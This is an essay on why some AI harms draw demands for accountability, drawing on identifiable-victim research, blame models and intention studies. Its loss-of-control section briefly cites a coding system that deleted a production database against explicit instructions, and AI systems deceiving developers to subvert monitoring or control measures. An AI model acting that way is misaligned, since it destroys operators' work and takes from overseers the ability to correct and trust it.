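# Why some AI harms lead to demands for accountability and others stay abstract

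## What it means for a harm to call for accountability

The public responds very unevenly to failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some bring outrage, lawsuits and new laws within months. Others, which may do as much damage or more, appear in expert reports and are widely agreed to be serious, but lead to no particular action. One explanation from moral psychology, the study of how people judge conduct, is that only some harms look like something somebody did to somebody else. This is especially relevant to the risk that people lose control of AI systems, because that risk may have no victim and no obvious culprit until a late stage.

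Two invented cases show the contrast. In the first, Marta, who has epilepsy, talks to a chatbot every evening. Each time, it addresses her by name and tells her she does not need her epilepsy tablets. There is an even chance that she will stop taking them and be seriously injured in a seizure. In the second, a company releases an AI model in a country of 50 million people. The model makes various accidents and attacks slightly more likely, which raises each inhabitant's risk of serious injury over the coming year by one in a hundred million.

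The expected harm, which is the number of people at risk multiplied by the added chance of injury for each, is half a serious injury in both cases. Yet it is easy to imagine Marta's sister calling a lawyer, while nobody in the second country would have an obvious reason to call one. If the extra injury did happen there, the injured person would probably never learn that the model was involved.

The two cases differ in several respects, and it is not obvious which difference leads people to demand accountability. The arithmetic does not show that the two companies behave equally badly, since one might reasonably hold that a 50% chance of injury to one person is worse than a tiny chance of injury to each of millions of people.

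### Five responses

A report that an AI failure "caused concern" could mean any of five things: people think the outcome was bad, worry about it, judge that an act was wrong, blame someone for what happened, or demand accountability. Demanding accountability means calling for a particular person or organisation to explain their actions, repair the damage, or accept punishment or restraint. Each of these responses can occur without the others, but they often occur together and so are easy to confuse.

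In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the field, the psychologist Bertram Malle (2020) noted that researchers had used "moral judgment" for measures as different as how bad a behaviour is, whether it is permissible, how wrong it is and how much blame the person deserves. Badness is the broadest of these notions and covers even breaking one's own leg. Moral wrongness applies to intentional acts that violate a moral norm, such as deliberately breaking someone else's leg. When Malle drew 100 uses of "morally wrong" at random from a large collection of American English, only one arguably referred to something unintentional.

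People worry about what might happen, so how much they worry about an event can differ from how bad it is. The Lisbon earthquake of 1755 was terrible, but nobody worries about it. A patient may worry a good deal the night before a routine operation, when nothing bad has happened. An act can also be wrong without a bad outcome. In experiments that Malle reviews, people rate a failed attempt to do harm as more wrong than accidental harm.

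People blame one another for accidents as well as for acts they consider wrong. The blame can be substantial if they think the person could have prevented the outcome and had a duty to do so. People blame a driver who reverses over a bicycle without checking the mirror, for example, even though the driver meant no harm. This matters for AI companies, which seldom intend the harm their products do.

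People often do not take the last step, from blame to a demand. A woman may blame her late father for the family's debts and ask nothing of anybody. Blaming in public has drawbacks for both sides, as Malle points out, and it exposes the accuser to questions about causes, intentions and what anyone could have prevented. Demands can also exist without blame. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain incidents whether or not they did anything wrong. According to *California SB 53* (2025), the copy of the law in the online archive AGORA, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and within 24 hours to a suitable authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

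The evidence that ordinary people keep these judgements apart is mixed. In one experiment on the trolley dilemma, where someone can divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of several, 65% of one group called the diversion permissible. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35% of another group should have called it morally wrong, but 49% did. Other studies in Malle's review found almost identical ratings whether the question was about wrongness, blame or what is forbidden. Malle suspects this is because those studies asked about acts already done and used rating scales for judgements that people tend to treat as yes or no. It seems safest to conclude that people can distinguish these judgements when a question prompts them to, but otherwise often treat them as the same. A poll in which most people say they worry about AI therefore shows little about whether they want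 any particular company held accountable.

### Harms and wrongs, agents and patients

The philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between harms and wrongs helps to explain why a bad outcome need not lead to a demand for accountability. For Feinberg, a harm is a setback to someone's interests, meaning anything in which that person has a stake. A wrong is unjust treatment, an act or omission that nobody can morally defend. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, applied the distinction to AI and found that most writing on "algorithmic harm" defines neither term and shifts between the two meanings.

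Their examples are meant to show that harm and wrongdoing can occur separately. Suppose an automated system helps a company decide on layoffs and picks out an employee for good reasons. Losing the job harms the employee, perhaps badly, but the company has not wronged anyone. Now suppose a hiring algorithm rejects a qualified applicant for belonging to a protected group, but the applicant disliked that company and has happily accepted a job elsewhere. The company has wronged the applicant, arguably without harming them.

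Whether a harm calls for accountability often depends on how it came about. People buried in an earthquake have not been wronged by the earthquake, but they may have been wronged by a builder who ignored the building code. A cook who cuts a finger at home has had an accident, but if the same cut happens in a dangerously run restaurant kitchen, the employer may well have wronged the cook. So we cannot tell from the injury alone whether anyone owes anything for it, and a person may suffer a real harm that no one else has a duty to make good.

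Feinberg's account of harm has known difficulties. It measures harm against how the person would otherwise have fared, so an injury that happens to prevent a worse one does not count as a harm, and it is hard to say which of a person's many interests should count. These difficulties matter less here than the distinction between harms and wrongs, because demands for accountability follow perceived wrongs more closely than harms. In the second invented case, the released model may never injure anybody. Philosophers disagree about whether exposing people to a small risk wrongs them, and most of the public has probably never considered the question.

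In moral psychology, a wrong has an agent, who acts and can be blamed, and a patient, who suffers and can be wronged. In the first case, Marta is clearly the patient, but it is less certain whether the agent is the company, the engineers or, in some people's eyes, the chatbot.

*The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) sets aside the philosophical question of whether a chatbot qualifies as an agent. It treats agency and patiency as two continuous dimensions along which people perceive minds, so a machine can strike people as somewhat of an agent and hardly at all a patient. Public reactions depend on these perceptions. If Marta's sister sees the chatbot as something that tried to hurt Marta, this will shape her anger whether or not the chatbot can try to do anything. It may also shape where she directs her anger, and anger at software does not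 automatically extend to the people who built and sold it.

### Morally legible harm

A morally legible harm is one that people readily see as a wrong, done to someone, for which someone must answer. The phrase "moral legibility" comes from the study of melodrama. According to *When Is Melodrama “Good”?*, which draws on the critic Peter Brooks, melodrama makes good and evil plain to an audience by presenting a recognisable villain or an innocent victim. (The researcher Wei Dai uses "legible" differently, for AI safety problems that company leaders and policymakers can readily understand.)

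Legibility describes how people respond to a harm, not how large the harm is or whether it is real. A false rumour that a chatbot had driven a child to injury would be highly legible for as long as people believed it. Now suppose the company in the second case had added one chance in a hundred thousand to each person's risk. The expected toll would rise from half an injury to 500, far beyond anything that could happen to Marta, yet the harm might be no more legible than before. An event's legibility can also change, since a good investigator or lawyer can sometimes find a name and a decision behind what had looked like bad luck.

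### Loss of control

Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside what their developers or operators intend and people can no longer reliably correct or stop them. Both conditions are necessary. A coding system once wiped a company's entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, but this was not loss of control because regaining control was simple.

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses that episode to show how far official definitions diverge. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which, read broadly, includes the deleted database. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is much stricter, requiring that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.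 The definition given above falls between the two. It includes an escape that takes engineers several days to end, but not a lapse that someone can end with a keystroke.

It also leaves out a slower possibility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts as loss of control both AI systems actively undermining the measures meant to control them and people passively ceding control. In passive cases, institutions come to rely on AI until they can no longer make decisions without it. The systems involved may do exactly what their operators want, so these cases would be even harder to see as a wrong.

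Control also belongs to someone in particular. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that writers on the subject rarely define control. Their own definition is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they observe that one party can lose control while another keeps it. A laboratory might lose track of an AI agent for a weekend while the government, the customers and the public carry on as before. Anyone who wants to hold someone accountable for such an event first has to establish who was supposed to be in control, and of what.

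Discussions of loss of control often mix up three things that are likely to draw different responses. The first is the ongoing risk, which exists even when nothing has happened and whose size is disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that some experts think human extinction is plausible, while others think catastrophic outcomes are implausible. A later review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), finds only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios but still supports continued monitoring. The second is an incident in which a system gets beyond its operators' control, but they recover it before anyone is seriously hurt. The third is a catastrophe. California's law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, from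 a single incident. The scale in Stix and colleagues extends to human extinction.

The middle category fits awkwardly into official definitions. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reserves the word "incident" for actual harm and calls a potential harm a "hazard". An escape that damaged nothing would therefore be a hazard, as would a danger that has not yet materialised. In California, a loss of control counts in its own right as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. However, if a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, the developer must report it even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

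### Three features that might make the difference

An explanation of why people neglect some harm has to point to features of the event that one can identify without first looking at their reaction. Citing the harm's lack of moral legibility would be circular, since it would amount to saying that people do not see it as a wrong because they do not see it as a wrong.

Three features recur in the research as possible reasons a harm calls for accountability. The first is an identified victim, a particular person already known to be the one harmed or already singled out by events. The second is an agent who seems to have intended the harm. The third is harm typicality, or how closely the event resembles the standard picture of a wrong, in which an intentional agent directly harms a vulnerable victim. This idea is central to the theory of dyadic morality, which the psychologists Chelsea Schein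 and Kurt Gray developed.

The candidate explanations overlap, which makes them harder to test. An event with an intentional agent and a clear victim resembles a typical harm, so a study that seems to support typicality may have detected only the effect of intention. Loss of control has some of the listed features but not others. The ongoing risk has no identified victim, but an AI system that deceives its developers may look very much like an intentional agent.

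Marta's case has all three features and the model release has none, so comparing the two cannot show which feature matters. Finding out requires pairs of cases that differ in only one respect. The easiest thing to vary is whether people know whom the danger threatens, while the danger itself stays the same.

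## Identified and statistical victims

In a 1968 essay on the value of preventing deaths, the economist Thomas Schelling contrasted individual lives with statistical ones. He wrote that the death of a particular person invokes "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe ...", and that most of this disappears when the death is a statistic. Psychologists later studied one part of what he had described and called it the identifiable victim effect, which means that people are more willing to help an identified victim than a statistical one, some unspecified member of a group.

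The usual example of an identified victim is Jessica McClure, a toddler who fell down a well in Texas in 1987. The public sent her family more than $700,000. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) points out that the same money might have saved hundreds of children if it had been spent on preventive health care.

Schelling's list includes guilt and responsibility, so he was describing more than generosity. Later experiments mostly measured donations, so there is much evidence on how generously people respond to identified victims, but very little on whether they also demand that someone be held accountable for the harm.

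### What "identifiable" can mean

Jessica differed from the children who would die in car accidents that year in several ways, and researchers have used "identifiable" for all of them. Suppose a hospital discovers that its AI scheduling system has dropped one patient from the cancer clinic's list. The victim is already determined, because the system dropped a particular patient, even though nobody knows which one until the staff search the records. Once they learn that she is Ana, a 52-year-old bus driver with two sons, she is also personally described. She is a single victim too, whereas the system could have dropped eight people, each as determined and as well described as Ana. A photograph of her in the waiting room would make her vivid, which a patient number and a date of birth would not.

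Identified victims usually differ from statistical ones in two further ways. Ana has certainly lost her appointment, while a statistical victim only might. She is also, in a sense, a group of one in which everybody has been harmed. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, tested four possible causes of the effect: vividness, certainty, hindsight and the proportion of the group at risk. According to Small and Loewenstein, the study found strong support only for proportion. For example, 100 deaths from a disease seem much more disturbing in a group of 100 people than across a whole country.

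Hindsight is a plausible explanation for the stronger response to identified victims, and the one most closely linked to accountability, but Jenni and Loewenstein found only weak support for it. The idea is that people judge an identified victim's case after the event, when it is easier to see who could have prevented it and to blame them. Before the event, nobody can take responsibility for every tragedy that might occur.

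### Determined but undescribed

Small and Loewenstein set out to vary determination alone. This is difficult because people who learn even a victim's name may be responding to the name. In their laboratory experiment, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University took part in groups of ten. Each student received tokens worth $10 and then drew a card. Students who drew one half of the cards kept their tokens, and those who drew the other half lost them. Each student who had kept the tokens could then give some to a student who had lost theirs. The giver knew the recipient only by a number, and nobody ever learned whose number it was. In one version the giver drew the number just before deciding how much to give, and in the other just after.

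Givers who had already drawn a number gave $3.42 on average, and those who had yet to draw one gave $2.12. Similar shares of the two groups gave nothing (15% and 19%), so drawing the number first affected how much people gave more than whether they gave.

The field experiment involved Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses for families in need. In public places around Pittsburgh, the researchers paid 234 people $5 each for an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter about four families on the charity's waiting list. In half the letters, the charity had already chosen which family would get the next house, and in the rest, it would choose later. None of the letters revealed which family it was. People gave an average of $2.93 if the family had been chosen and $2.33 if it had not. In the first group 69.5% gave something, compared with 56.9% in the second.

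These experiments are clever, but their statistical support is modest. The field result is right at the conventional threshold for significance. In the laboratory, the researchers assigned whole groups to one version or the other, so the 76 students provide fewer than 76 independent observations. If the finding is right, it applies directly to the hospital. News that the system has dropped somebody should trouble people more than news that it will probably drop somebody this month, even though neither report describes a person.

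### A photograph and a lesson about bias

The best-known experiment instead varied how the victims were described. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, approached 121 people sitting alone in a university student centre in Pennsylvania and paid each of them five one-dollar bills for a survey about technology products. The money came with a letter inviting them to give some of it to Save the Children for hunger relief in Africa. Some people read facts about the scale of the famine, while others saw a picture of a little girl and read a few lines about her.

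Half of each group first read a short lesson on how people react more strongly to specific people with problems than to statistics. Its example contrasted Jessica McClure with road deaths among children. The average gifts were as follows.

| | Facts about the famine | One girl, with a picture |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| After the lesson | $1.26 | $1.36 |

People who had read the lesson gave almost the same amount to the two appeals, because they gave less to the girl while giving to the statistical victims barely changed. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that sympathy drives gifts to an identified victim and that deliberation can suppress sympathy but cannot create it where there was little.

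After running the study, Small and colleagues noticed a flaw in the lesson. Participants read that people give "more" to identified victims, and might have taken this to mean "too much". The researchers ran a second experiment to compare the original wording with a version about people giving "less" to statistical victims. In another experiment, they printed statistics next to the girl's story. In a fourth, they put people in a calculating frame of mind before the appeal. They concluded from the four experiments that making people think analytically lowers total giving.

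The evidence for sympathy as the cause is weaker than this account suggests. When asked how upset, touched or sympathetic they felt, people who saw the girl did not score significantly higher than people who read the statistics. But feelings correlated more closely with donations among people who saw the girl without the lesson (.55) than in the other three groups (.33 to .39).

The debiasing result suggests that argument may not raise concern about diffuse AI risks. Telling people that Marta's case and the model release carry the same expected harm might make them slightly less concerned about Marta without making them more concerned about the release.

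### One child or eight

Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked in 2005 whether the number of victims matters too. They told participants about a costly treatment that could save either one sick child or a group of eight for the same total sum. Some participants also learned the children's names and ages and saw their pictures. *Compassion Fade* reports that people tended to feel more distress and compassion for a single identified child than for a group, even an identified one. Without names and pictures, the number of children made no difference to giving. Kogut and Ritov's explanation was that people see an individual as a coherent unit in a way that they do not see a group.

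Researchers use the term "compassion fade" for a decline in feeling and in willingness to help as the number of victims rises. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) describes later work in which giving fell as soon as a second child was added to the first, unless the appeal presented the two as related. Compassion fade goes further than insensitivity to numbers, since an insensitive donor would give $3 whether one child or eight were ill, while a donor showing compassion fade would give less for eight.

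### Larger tests

The effect still has a strong reputation. In April 2026, *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026), which tests language models for the effect, called it "one of the most robust findings in moral psychology and behavioral economics". That description is hard to reconcile with the larger studies of the past decade.

In 2016, Lee and Feeley pooled 41 comparisons from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of .05 between identifying the victim and helping. Squared, that means identification accounts for 0.25 per cent of the variation in how much people help. If gifts vary about as much as they did in the Pennsylvania student centre, a correlation of .05 amounts to a difference of about 20 cents on a five-dollar scale. Small and colleagues had found a difference of $1.66. The average correlation was higher, at .10, in studies with a single identified victim, and slightly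 negative in studies that identified a group.

Even .05 may be too high, because journals publish positive results more readily than null ones. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same studies with a correction for this and found a correlation of .002, which would be worth less than a cent. They also repeated the experiment with the little girl and did not reproduce its result. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports their estimate that the effect explained 0.0% of the variation, and at most 0.3%.

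Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated Kogut and Ritov's experiment. They recruited 2,003 Americans online, of whom 1,835 passed their checks, compared with little more than a hundred students in Israel in the original study. Participants read about one sick child or eight, with or without names and pictures, and stated how much of an imagined $5 they would give. Neither the number of children nor their identification made a detectable difference to giving, distress or sympathy. Only nationality mattered, with participants offering somewhat less to children described as Russian.

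Majumder and colleagues also point out that eight dying children did not move people more than one did, though they ought to have. So even if identifying a victim has no special effect, that does not mean people respond to the size of a harm. A failure that injures eight people may get no more attention than a failure that injures one, with or without a photograph of the victims.

One reply from defenders of the effect is that the gifts in the replication were imaginary and capped at $5. The criticism of the cap is fair, because the average gift was about $3 and more than a third of one group chose the maximum, so the cap may have hidden a difference. The objection to imaginary money is weaker, because the study that Majumder and colleagues repeated had also used it. Hart and colleagues cite an experiment by Lesner and Rasmussen with real fundraising letters, in which portraying a victim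 rather than giving statistics again made no difference.

Another possible reply is that people may have stopped responding to photographs of hungry children after seeing them in charity appeals for decades. Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024) tried to get round this problem in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*. In one of their five studies, which had 7,996 participants in total, they asked people to build up a detailed mental picture of a poor child who gets no present on Christmas Day. These people's average distress was between 4.6 and 4.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 among people who had read only a general appeal, but their hypothetical donations were no higher.

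The researchers then used a letter that had produced a robust effect in earlier research, written by the parents of a girl who had died of cancer. This time people gave less after reading the letter ($55.51 on average) than after reading a general description of the hospital's work ($70.70). However, the letter is an odd test of helping, because nobody could help the girl any more and the money would go to 20 other children. Those who read the letter did report more distress. If the story had included a negligent doctor, some of that distress might have been directed at the doctor, but the researchers had no reason to include one.

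A third reply is that the method behind the .002 estimate can understate small effects. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* makes this criticism of such methods in general, though it does not discuss identified victims. They average over many models, some of which fix the effect at exactly zero, and this can make a small real effect look smaller. The blog reports a simulation of 100 sets of studies in which effects varied widely around a true average of 0.20 (on a scale where 0.2 conventionally counts as small) and only positive results were published. The method returned an average of about 0.065, and in 31 of the 100 runs it gave moderate support to the false conclusion that there was no effect. The .002 estimate therefore does not prove that there is no effect. But the case against a large effect does not depend on the correction. In the biggest study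 that Lee and Feeley pooled, with 12,802 participants, the raw correlation was .004, and the failed replications needed no correction.

These tests all varied description, number or both, but none varied determination alone. Lee and Feeley left Small and Loewenstein's experiments out of their average because the people whom the money would help did not meet their definition of victims. So the finding that people care more once a victim exists, even one they know nothing about, is untouched by the recent failures mainly because nobody in this line of work has retested it. I would not be confident in a 2003 result with p-values of 0.02 and 0.05, but nobody has refuted it.

 

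### Proportion, comparison and time

Other features of a harm have had more reliable effects than a name and a face. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, ran the same tests on seven such features with 9,187 participants, who judged medical projects either singly or side by side. Proportion had by far the largest effect on people who saw only one project. On a 100-point scale, they rated a project that could treat six patients out of six at about 79, and one that could treat six out of a hundred at between 44 and 50. Even a project that treated four out of four scored far higher than one that treated six out of a hundred.

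Jenni and Loewenstein found in 1997 that people are more concerned about harm when the victims make up a larger share of the group at risk. This matters for AI because successful AI products have so many users. If a chatbot with 100 million users leads 50 of them into serious injury, it has harmed one user in two million. The same 50 injuries at a single school would be a catastrophe. Some of what looks like indifference to statistical victims may be a response to the small share of users harmed.

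Identification had some effect in Erlandsson's experiments. People rated a project for three identified patients eight to ten points higher than one for three unidentified patients, although they did not set aside significantly more money for it. When they had to choose between the two, 73% in one study and 65% in the other chose the identified patients. But when they had to choose between one identified patient and three unidentified ones, most went by the number of patients, and only 13% chose the one.

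Delay was harder to overcome. When asked to choose between treating four patients now and six in a year, 80% of people chose the four. People who saw only one of these projects rated them about equally, so the preference for the present appeared only in comparison, whereas the preference for a single identified victim collapsed in comparison. The victims of a danger like loss of control would mostly be in the future, so delay may be a bigger obstacle to demands for accountability than the lack of identified victims.

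### From helping to accountability

In almost all of these experiments, nobody has done anything wrong. The victims suffer from famine, cancer, poverty or an unlucky card draw, and participants decide whether to help. In the terms of moral psychology, there is a patient, who is harmed, but no agent, who does the harm. Because participants have nobody to blame, their gifts cannot show whether people blame more when a victim is identified.

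Identifying a victim should arguably affect blame more than giving, because blaming someone costs no money. Moche and colleagues found that identification raised distress without raising donations, but that distress might still turn into anger if people had someone to be angry with. People do get angrier at identified wrongdoers than at unidentified ones, but that effect comes from identifying the culprit, not the victim.

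Attention to a victim can also turn into criticism of the victim. *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* notes that identification can reduce helping when people can blame the victims for their plight. Dawtry, Callan and colleagues (2020), in *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos*, combined a meta-analysis with new experiments and concluded that people disparage even innocent victims more when their suffering has a greater emotional impact. A moving account of Marta's seizure might lead some readers to ask why she took medical advice from a chatbot.

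Demanding accountability is more like supporting a public policy than giving to charity, and older studies found that focusing on a single victim can produce less support for policy. Hart and colleagues describe research by Shanto Iyengar in which Americans supported welfare programmes less after a story about one poor person than after statistics on poverty. In an earlier study by Hart, people supported climate policy more after reading about the danger to many polar bears than after reading about the danger to one. A possible explanation is that a story about an individual leads people to look for causes in that person's life, while statistics make them think of institutions.

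Hart and colleagues later measured feelings, donations, volunteering and policy support together, which earlier researchers had rarely done. In their first study, 924 people read about one poor mother, five named mothers, millions of mothers, or one mother alongside the millions. Their second study, with 1,085 people, adapted the appeal about the hungry girl. In the original comparison, only the girl's appeal had included a picture, told a story and explained what the money would do. When the researchers removed these differences, the number of victims had no significant effect on any of the measures, including policy support.

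None of the experimenters discussed here directly tested whether a known victim makes people angrier at a company. In a simple test, people would read about the same AI failure and the same decision by the same company, then judge what the company owed. The injured user would be either determined or not, and either described or not. Until someone runs such a test, the claim is an inference from charity appeals, where the effect is itself very small.

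### What a known victim supplies

An identified victim can lead to accountability even if the public feels no particular sympathy. Suppose Marta stopped taking her tablets after talking to a chatbot. Her sister could hire a lawyer and bring a claim, using the chat logs to show what the chatbot told Marta and the medical record to show when she stopped taking the tablets and what happened next.

The country with the released model has nothing comparable. Suppose that about one inhabitant in a thousand suffers a serious injury in an ordinary year. That makes 50,000 injuries, and the number would vary by more than 200 from year to year through chance alone. Nobody could detect an increase of half an injury. In the version where the model causes 500 extra injuries, a careful statistician might suspect that something was wrong, but could not tell which 500 of the 50,500 injured people the model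 had harmed. The probability that it caused any particular person's injury would be about 1%. Civil courts in common-law countries generally require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, so each of the 500 would probably lose, even though the company had harmed them.

A known victim can also be a witness. Marta can describe how the chatbot addressed her, correct the company's version of events and answer questions from a journalist or a committee. She has a reason to keep asking questions after other people have lost interest, just as bereaved families often keep asking. Someone whose risk has gone up by one in a hundred million has no such reason, and organising 50 million people with equally little at stake would take far more effort than the benefit to any one of them would justify.

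Finally, until someone is injured, a company can reply that the danger is speculative, and it may be right. Once there is an injured person, harm has occurred, and the argument is about cause and fault.

These practical advantages make determination important regardless of Small and Loewenstein's experiments. When the hospital learns that its system has dropped one patient, the staff can search the records until they find Ana, and she can then complain. No search of records would identify the person whom the released model injured. But Ana's complaint has to be against someone, and the scheduling system may be the only thing that appears to have made a decision about her.

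## Intention and moral outrage at machines

If a clerk had removed Ana from the cancer clinic's list because he disliked her, most people would be furious with him. If he had misread a patient number, they would be less angry, and some would ask why nobody had checked his work. Ana loses the same appointment in both cases. When scheduling software drops her, it is harder to say which case hers resembles, if either.

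### From a bad event to blame

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) proposes an order in which people work through questions about blame. In its "path model", an observer first notices an event that violates a norm, such as a patient missing treatment she needs, and then considers whether an agent caused it. If no agent did, the observer may feel angry, sad or worried but has nobody to blame. If an agent did, the observer considers whether the agent acted intentionally, and the path divides depending on the answer.

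For an intentional act, people look at the agent's reasons. Some reasons justify what would otherwise be wrong, as in Malle's example of a father who hurts his daughter while pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot to prevent an infection. Selfish or vengeful reasons increase blame. For an unintentional act, such as reversing over a bicycle, people blame the agent only if they think it had both an obligation to prevent the event and the capacity to foresee and prevent it.

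The clerk who disliked Ana acted intentionally and for a bad reason. The clerk who misread the number did not mean to drop her, but it was his job to get the number right and he could easily have checked it. People don't have to go through every step in turn. When they hear about a school shooting, they conclude at once that someone caused the harm, meant to cause it and had no justification.

Software poses a problem early in this sequence. For Malle and colleagues, people can properly blame an agent only if it can understand norms and deliberately adjust its behaviour to them, which is why nobody blames an infant. A scheduling program seems to fail this test. People can still judge the hospital, which installed the program and had a duty to check that it worked. But this takes an extra step, and because the hospital did not mean to drop anyone, the model treats the harm as unintentional,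 which usually makes blame milder.

When Malle and colleagues published the model, researchers had tested its parts separately but not the whole. Evidence on obligation was especially thin, because most experimenters had used stories in which the duty was obvious. Spellman replied in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* that people may instead go back and forth between blame, causes and thoughts of what might have happened otherwise. If so, people who already distrust an AI company may be quicker to conclude that it caused an injury.

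### Wrongness, punishment and luck

Hal and Peter both drive home drunk on a snowy day and lose control of their cars. Hal hits a tree, while Peter hits and kills a girl. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter at least two and a half years in prison. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) used this example to introduce a puzzle. The two men seem to have behaved equally wrongly, yet few people would want to punish them equally.

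Cushman wrote stories that separately varied what an agent believed, what the agent wanted and what happened. In one, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. She either thinks the heat will burn her partner's hand or does not, and she either wants this to happen or does not. Her partner then either gets burned or happens to let go in time. Separate groups of 160 people judged how wrong or permissible the behaviour was, or how much blame or punishment the agent deserved. The table shows the share of the variation in their judgements that each factor explained.

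| Judgement | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Judgements of wrongness depended almost entirely on the agent's state of mind, whereas blame and punishment also depended on whether anyone got hurt. Belief consistently mattered more than desire. Cushman remarks that it is wrong to serve a guest a cake you believe is poisoned, even if you have no wish to harm them. Similarly, what an AI company believed about its product's dangers should affect people's judgements more than whether it wanted anyone to suffer. But the stories told participants what Jenny believed, and in a real dispute people would have to infer what the company believed.

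In a further experiment, Jenny's partner lets go of the metal but then picks up a different hot piece and is burned anyway. When Jenny had meant to burn her partner, people blamed her less in this version than when nobody was burned at all, even though her attempt was the same. Cushman explains this by proposing that people make moral judgements through two processes. In the first, they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the second, they start from an action and consider the mental state behind it. When something else caused the harm, the first process clears Jenny, which lowers the overall blame. When there is no harm, only the second process applies.

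If Cushman is right, people will judge an AI incident that hurts nobody mainly by what they think somebody had in mind. Carelessness is also harder to see in such cases. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), a review of when intentions affect moral judgement, describes experiments by Kneer and Machery in which people inferred more negligence when the same conduct led to worse harm. People also favoured harsher penalties for severe harm, even after the researchers controlled for perceived negligence. A company whose careless testing injures nobody may therefore seem less careless than it was.

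### Harm as a side effect

Critics often accuse AI companies of going ahead with a profitable product despite knowing it would do harm. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, tested how people judge a case of this kind. He approached 78 people in a Manhattan park with a story about a company chairman. The vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he does not care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment.

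Of the people who read this story, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Others read the same story, except that the programme would help the environment, and 77% of them said he had not helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar difference among 42 people who read about a lieutenant sending soldiers into, or out of, the enemy's line of fire. Across both experiments, people gave the agent an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the side effect was bad, but only 1.4 for praise when it was good.

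The side-effect effect has held up much better than the identifiable victim effect. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* records two successful replications. One was part of the large Many Labs 2 project, which found a bigger difference than Knobe had (1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45).

*Unconsidered intentional actions* describes two explanations for this. Some researchers think that moral considerations are part of what people ordinarily mean by "intentional", while others think that the wish to blame the chairman biases how people use the word. On either view, someone can seem to have harmed others intentionally without having wanted to.

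The result may not extend to risky AI products. Knobe's chairman learns that the programme *will* harm the environment and says he does not care. The directors of an AI company are more likely to hear that a model *might* slightly raise the chance of an attack, and to say that they care a great deal.

### Motive, recklessness and negligence

The word "intention" can cover several different states of mind. Suppose a manager at Ana's hospital takes her off the list to free a slot. He intends to remove her, and his motive is his reason for wanting the slot, perhaps a friend who needed it or a target he had to meet. Motives can change how people judge an otherwise identical act. Kupfer and colleagues describe an experiment by Mark Alicke about a driver who causes an accident while speeding home to hide something from his parents. People saw the driver as more reckless or selfish if he was hiding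 cocaine than an anniversary present.

The manager would be reckless if he knew that the new scheduling software sometimes dropped patients and used it anyway without any checks. He would be negligent if he was unaware of the danger but any reasonably careful manager would have recognized it. Criminal law in the United States and England generally punishes intentional wrongdoing most severely, then recklessness, then negligence, and usually does not punish pure accidents.

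The law can also disregard states of mind. Under strict liability, the responsible party must answer for the harm however careful it was. Kupfer and colleagues note that lawmakers have often taken this approach to unusually dangerous activities and to new risks spread over many people, such as nuclear power and aviation. Many places once excused owners for their dog's first bite because they could not have known the dog was dangerous, but later made them liable for that bite too. A written rule can therefore create legal accountability for a harm without an intentional agent, but it can't create public anger as easily.

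### The algorithmic outrage deficit

Amazon developed a program to screen job applicants but scrapped it after finding that it marked down CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Amazon says it never used the program. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring, modelled on this case. In most of them, participants read about AeonTech, an invented company that hired almost no women as software engineers. An initial screening had systematically given women lower star ratings than men. Some participants read that an algorithm did the screening, and others that a human resources specialist did.

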